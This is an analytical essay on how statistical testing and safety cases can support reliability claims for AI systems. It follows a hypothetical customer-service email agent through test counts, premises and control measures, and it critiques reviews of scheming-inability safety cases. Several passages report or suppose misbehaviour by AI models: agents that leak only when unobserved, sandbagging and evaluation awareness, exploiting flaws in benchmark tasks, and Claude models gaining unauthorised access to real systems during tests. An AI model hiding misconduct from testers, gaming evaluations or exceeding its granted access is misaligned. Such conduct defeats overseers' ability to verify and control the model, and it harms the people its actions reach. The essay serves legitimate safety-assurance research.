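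The 50% is hard to justify. A company with a long record of similar products could compare their predicted and actual failure rates, but an AI developer may have no such record for a new kind of model. Later versions of the method relax other assumptions. For example, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allows the results of different tests to be correlated, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lets the assessor begin with a stated confidence that the software meets its engineering goal.

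None of this helps if the component behaves differently in tests than in real use. A clean test is evidence against large values of *q* because the calculation assumes that *q* is the same in both. It is no evidence against faults that appear only in real use.

Even a small suspicion of such behaviour can outweigh all other evidence in the estimate of failure probability. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent passes every test and always leaks in use. It divides the other 99% equally between no faults and ordinary faults. In the worst case, ordinary faults would have been so obvious that the clean test rules them out. That leaves an agent with no faults, initially given 49.5%, and one that passes every test and then leaks, initially given 1%. The chance of the second nearly doubles, to almost 2%, and the expected failure probability is about 70 times the 0.00028 in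 the original example.

### A proposal to certify AI like aircraft

Levy and Perl want regulators to adopt numerical limits for AI, and cite aviation as proof that this is possible. Under their proposal, a public authority would first decide how often a system may fail and what range of conditions it must handle. The developer would then use a statistical method called RoMA to test whether the system meets that limit.

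Separating these stages is a good idea because it would make the authority take public responsibility for the limit and prevent the developer from choosing one after seeing the results. But the comparison with aviation is misleading. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applies to aircraft systems, and regulators certify software without measuring whether it meets such a limit. DO-178C's good record therefore supports careful development, not the kind of test that Levy and Perl propose.

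Levy and Perl's main example is a car that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians and brake. The authority would allow one failure in a billion hours and divide this allowance among glare, damage to the lens and electronic noise in the sensor, according to how often each occurs. If glare were present 1% of the time, the failure rate during glare could be 100 times glare's share of the allowance. The developer would then take images in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian, make many small random changes to each one, and estimate how often the changes cause a mistake. Levy and Perl describe this procedure but report no measurements from a real braking system.

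Because the test starts only with images that the network gets right, it doesn't count pedestrians the network misses under ordinary conditions, even if it misses one in 100. The test also estimates failures per altered image, while the limit is per hour of driving. To convert one rate to the other, the developer would need to know how many such images the car meets in an hour and how many mistakes in a row would prevent it from braking.

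RoMA isn't distribution-free, because it relies on a normal curve fitted to the network's scores, and checking the fit reveals little about very rare failures. A failure probability of one in a billion corresponds to scores about six standard deviations from the curve's centre, but a sample of 1,000 rarely contains any beyond about three and a half. Suppose one altered image in 100,000 causes a mistake for a reason that doesn't affect the other scores. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of these images, even though they are 10,000 times as common as a one-in-a-billion limit allows.

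Levy and Perl cite tests that compared RoMA with exact calculations. RoMA's error was less than 1% for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks and 0.17 percentage points in a test with text. These errors would be small for a failure rate of 6%, as in the text example, but 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion.

If the scores don't fit a normal curve, the developer may narrow the range of conditions until the scores fit, and must list the conditions that remain uncertified. This is sound as long as the car never meets those conditions, but they may be the ones in which the network behaves most erratically.

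Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality to combine the results from many images. It bounds the error of an average without assuming a particular distribution, but it can't correct errors in the normal curves fitted to individual images. It is also very inefficient for rare failures, because it allows for the widest possible spread in the results. An error margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires more than 2 billion billion images, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second. The zero-failure bound would require 4.6 billion tests without a failure, about 500 million times fewer.

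RoMA also excludes malicious attacks by design. It covers accidental failures, such as those caused by random noise in a camera, but not failures caused by someone who searches for an image that will fool the network. That scope might be reasonable for a sealed component that only its maker can reach, but the email agent reads messages from anyone who has its address.

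## Which claims in a safety case can rest on such a number?

Suppose the email company wants to put its agent and filter to work in the customer service department, and drafts two claims for its safety case:

- Claim A: in its first 90 days, the agent leaks confidential data by accident in at most one task in 10,000.
- Claim B: the agent will not leak confidential data on purpose.

A task is one message that the agent tries to send. A leak is accidental if its cause, such as a misread address, has nothing to do with whether anyone is checking. It is deliberate if the agent behaves as though it were choosing when to leak, whether or not it has anything like a desire to leak.

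### Claim A: 30,000 clean tests and six premises

If 30,000 test messages produce no leak, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on the tested distribution is at most one in 10,000.

Claim A could also refer to the number of leaks that actually happen. The agent will write 18,000 messages in 90 days, so the claim would allow one leak. The same test supports this version almost as well. If leaks are independent, the chance that the agent passes the test and then leaks two or more times in 18,000 messages is at most about 5%, whatever the true failure rate. A rate high enough to make two leaks likely would probably have made the agent fail the test.

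Neither version follows from the count alone. The company first has to say which system it tested. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes this step as drawing a boundary around the parts of the world that the designer controls. If the boundary is too small, some risks that the designer is responsible for go unaddressed. The email company's boundary should contain the model, its instructions, the filter, the mail server and every tool the agent can use. Long adds that safety engineers usually consider harm from intended use, not from attacks. Claim A has the same limit, so the company needs a separate claim about people who write to the agent to trick it.

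The count supports Claim A only if six premises are true. Each has an obvious defeater.

| Premise | Defeater | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The test messages are a random sample of customer service mail | Most of them came from a few long threads | A record of the draw, and a count of messages per thread |
| The mix of messages stays the same for 90 days | A product recall brings in a kind of message that the test lacked | A forecast of the quarter's mail, and a weekly comparison of message types |
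| The grader recognises leaks | It misses the same leaks as the filter | Its hit rate on leaks that the filter is known to have missed |
| The model, instructions and filter stay the same | The supplier updates the model overnight | A contract that fixes the version, and a log of the version behind each message |
| The agent's tools and permissions stay the same | Somebody gives it access to the payroll | Access settings, and a rule that any change suspends the agent |
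| The log includes every failure | Developers discarded awkward cases | A test plan dated before the test, and the complete log |

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses similar premises in software engineers' terms. Statistical testing needs an operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs), a harness that runs the tests, and an oracle (a grader).

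A test of exactly 30,000 messages leaves no margin for error in the premises. Suppose the grader recognises 80% of leaks, and some kinds of message may become up to 1.5 times as common as in the test. The company then needs 30,000 × 1.5/0.8, or 56,250, clean messages, even if it knows both figures exactly. And if one message in 10,000 is of a kind that the test couldn't contain, and the agent leaks every time, those leaks alone reach Claim A's limit. More tests can't rule out such leaks, but access controls might prevent them.

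### Keeping the number valid

The company should settle its test plan before anyone sees a result. The plan must state the number of messages, where they come from, what counts as a leak, who does the grading and what happens to borderline cases. Guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI testing bodies, follows the same order, with objectives before the test protocol.

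Without a plan, developers can easily explain failures away. An agent that leaks exactly one message in 10,000 leaks three times on average in 30,000 tests and has a 5% chance of passing with no leaks. If the developers can find reasons to exclude up to three leaks, perhaps because a price was about to become public anyway, the agent's chance of passing rises to 65%.

After every fix, the company has to draw fresh messages. If the test finds two leaks and the developers correct the filter, a second run on the same 30,000 messages will be clean even if the corrected filter catches only those two. But each fresh test is another chance to pass by luck. An agent that leaks one message in 10,000 has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests. The company can keep that agent's total chance of passing below 5%, however many tests it runs, by allowing 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the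 second, and half as much each time after that. The first test then takes about 36,900 clean messages, and each later one takes about 6,900 more than the one before.

Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem even when nobody changes the system. With one leak, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the leak rate falls to one in 10,000 after about 47,400 messages. With two leaks it takes 63,000, and with three 77,500. A company that extends its test to the next of these totals whenever it finds another leak, up to three times, will pass an agent that leaks one message in 10,000 about 11% of the time, not 5%. It should either fix the total in advance or use a betting method, which remains valid however often the company checks the results.

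Finally, the certificate has to lapse when the system changes. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) ties confidence in a system to its operation within a defined scope and requires new checks at intervals or after particular events. If the email company's supplier updates the agent's model every month and each version needs 30,000 newly graded messages, grading takes 6,000 hours a year, more than three people's full-time work.

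An update to the filter can require much less work. If the company has graded everything the agent tried to send, including what the old filter blocked, it can run the new filter on the same messages and reuse the grades. This is valid only if nobody used those messages to develop the update, and the company must still correct for the number of updates it tests. An update to the agent's model requires new grades, because the new agent writes different messages.

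### Why Claim B needs something else

Claim B is that something will never happen, but sampling can only show that it is rare. The problem is worse because the claim is about an agent that might behave differently when it thinks somebody is checking.

An agent that leaks only when it is sure nobody is looking could pass all 30,000 tests, just like one that never leaks on purpose, so the company can't tell from a clean result which of the two it has.

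In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that the evidence in Anthropic's published document on the safety of Claude 4 might have looked the same if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. The blogger doubted that it was, but said that little of this doubt came from that evidence.

Tests would be informative if the company could show what Cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning the agent behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude, but the request is only evidence of what Anthropic wanted.

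The company can make more progress by replacing Claim B with claims that evidence can reach:

- The agent isn't capable of planning a leak and hiding it.
- If it tried, other controls would stop it or limit the damage.
- Nothing in its training or its internal activations suggests that it would try.

A count can support part of the claim about controls. The company could ask people to play a disloyal agent and write 300 leaks, disguised as well as they can. If the controls stop all 300, the company can say with 95% confidence that they stop at least 99% of attempts like these. It then has to argue that the agent's own attempts would be no more skilful and that the agent wouldn't look for the one disguise in 1,000 that works.

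Bloomfield and Rushby rely mainly on such controls. In their view, engineers can trust a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely, which isn't feasible for a large neural network. They therefore want designers to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can check. In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has moved from using AI safely to making the AI itself safe, and they think it should move the other way.

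This advice works well when a simple rule can recognise the danger. Without understanding a message, a mail server can block any file from the customer database going to an outside address, but it can't detect whether a friendly paragraph gives away next month's price. A guard that can detect this has to understand language, so it is probably another AI model that nobody can check completely. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings, and suggest using several different guards.

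### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried to show that the model wasn't capable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want. Their top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm because the model lacks at least one of these abilities. It cited published research and its own analysis of threats to show that both abilities are necessary, and the model's poor results on specially designed tasks to show that Gemini lacked them.

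The logic is valid, and DeepMind didn't have to prove that the model's goals were good, but the conclusion depends on whether the premises are true. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reported the conclusions of six reviewers who had each worked on the case for about one day a week over three months. They used the Assurance 2.0 method and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the developer's bias in the system's favour. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it. They then listed defeaters for each step, worked out their own routes to severe harm, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the original case fails.

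They used two accidents to argue against the premise about stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change.

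The CrowdStrike example is strong evidence against the broad claim that the model could not cause severe harm. The Knight Capital example is weaker, because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming that the text of DeepMind's paper often makes, because neither accident involved a hidden goal. They do suggest, though, that a schemer might need to get only one change past review.

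The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had tested only the language model, when it should have tested the whole system. They described a realistic deployment as having 11 components, including memory, tools, access rules, monitors and the people who review the work. With memory, the model could find out where it was running, and a series of harmless-looking steps could hide a harmful plan, so the whole system might have abilities that the model lacked on its own. The email company would make the same mistake if it tested its agent's model in a chat window and then gave the agent a year of mail and permission to send messages.

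The result also depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by AISI in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. Such a score is only a lower limit on the model's ability, but an inability argument needs an upper limit.

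The reviewers graded the evidence in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in deployment. Their grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern. The grades for deployment were lower because those claims also depend on the transport assumption.

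Their most general conclusion was that behavioural tests of a black-box model alone can't give enough assurance for a decision where failure could be severe. They cite Bloomfield and Rushby in support, but Bloomfield also helped to write the review, so the citation isn't independent. The arithmetic of rare failures and the ability of models to recognise tests support the conclusion better. But the reviewers go too far in criticising DeepMind for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging. Nobody can prove that, and a safety case only has to reduce the doubt to an acceptable level.

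DeepMind had qualified its own claims. Its abstract describes a model that does badly on the tests as "almost certainly" incapable of severe harm through scheming, which is weaker than "could not". It listed some defeaters that it called important, but argued that the case would still hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers replied that DeepMind hadn't measured the remaining risk or explained why it was acceptable, and that a date is a poor substitute for a measurable limit. Developers are working to make models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because customers want those abilities, so ordinary product development can invalidate an inability case. The reviewers suggest reopening a case after a model update, a jump in ability, a wider deployment or news of a new threat.

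DeepMind clarified what its top claim meant before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft. It also has a reasonable defence, which the reviewers partly make themselves. They judged the safety case by the standard for a release, though they couldn't tell whether it had supported a decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and said its gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

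### What companies do now

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. The proposal moves the safety argument from release to training, when a model may already be able to act on real systems. A developer must therefore make its case before it can sample from the finished model.

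OpenAI's guidance asks outside evaluators to state exactly what they tested, including the model, its tools, the software around it and the number of attempts, and to look for reasons the score might be wrong. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers removed successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours.

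In another example, a test for sandbagging, the research organisation Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it was aware of being in an alignment test in 52% of cases, compared with none in the control condition. OpenAI says its guidance doesn't settle how to test for misalignment, and the email company would need such a test for Claim B.

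Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. Such a comparison can help in choosing between two models, but it can't support Claim A, because the better one may still leak more than one message in 10,000.

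Outside review is becoming more thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. They took on the review before Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get access similar to an employee's. The new access is a large improvement for a claim like A, because a reviewer who sees only the report can check the arithmetic but needs the logs to find out whether anyone discarded failures.

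Recent incidents show that a basic premise about a test can be false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company's test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but it was misconfigured. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

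Anthropic's *Alignment* page also lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Some of these actions affected real websites, including government ones, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The email company could make a similar mistake by assuming that its test mail server delivers nothing. If the server did deliver mail, information leaked in the test would reach real recipients. Sealing the test makes it safer, but it can also weaken the argument that the results apply to real use, because the agent can't meet everything it would meet on the live internet.

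### How confident should anyone be in the whole case?

*Assurance 2.0* recommends that each step in a safety case be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the larger claim must also be true. For Claim A, the step "The agent passed 30,000 tests, so it will rarely leak" is only persuasive, because it leaves several doubts unstated. Adding the six premises makes those doubts explicit, and the company then has to find evidence for each premise.

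Deductive steps also let us add up the doubts. Suppose the company gives each of the six premises a 5% chance of being false and allows another 5% for an unlucky test. The total doubt is at most 35%, however the premises are related, so a case whose only published figure is "95% confidence" might warrant only 65% confidence. The chance that everything holds is about 70% if the doubts are independent, and could be as high as 95% if they all have the same cause.

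Strictly speaking, the company would need a prior belief about the failure rate to treat the 5% chance of an unlucky test as the probability that the claim is false, as in conservative Bayesian inference.

Raising the confidence level of the count from 95% to 99% increases the lower limit for the whole case from 65% to 69%, but takes about 16,000 more clean messages and 270 more hours of grading. Reducing the doubt about the grader from 5% to 1% increases the limit by the same amount, and a few hundred well-chosen leaks might be enough to do that.

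Safety engineers disagree about whether to publish such a figure. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) supports measurement. It defines assurance as justified confidence that a component has a certain property, and expresses that confidence through the uncertainty in a measurement of the property. For the filter, this could be a probability distribution over its failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby also treat confidence as a subjective probability, but want the argument to be sound before anyone calculates one.

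The reviewers of DeepMind's case considered using numbers but decided not to publish any, because they thought the probabilities would be highly subjective and many pieces of evidence overlapped. A calculation wouldn't settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The reviewers found that trying to weigh the evidence made their thinking more disciplined, but they didn't find the outputs directly useful.

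Stating a probability in words doesn't avoid these problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across most situations is "very unlikely" in its models. This conclusion is supported by four sub-claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". The sub-claims are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of the actual training, and an assessment of the models' behaviour.

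How much the four arguments together lower the chance of misalignment depends on whether they share an assumption, such as that a misaligned model would have shown signs of it by now. If a reader starts at 50% and each argument alone would divide the odds of misalignment by three, the chance falls to about 1% if the four are independent, but perhaps only to 25% if they are not. Both results could be described as "unlikely", yet a regulator might accept the first and reject the second.

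A single figure for a whole safety case is a poor basis for approving a release because it doesn't show which assumption matters most. Rough figures for each premise are more useful, as long as the company gives its reasons for them and says which doubts have a common cause. If a reviewer thinks the grader is worse than the company believes, they can change that one figure and see whether Claim A still holds.
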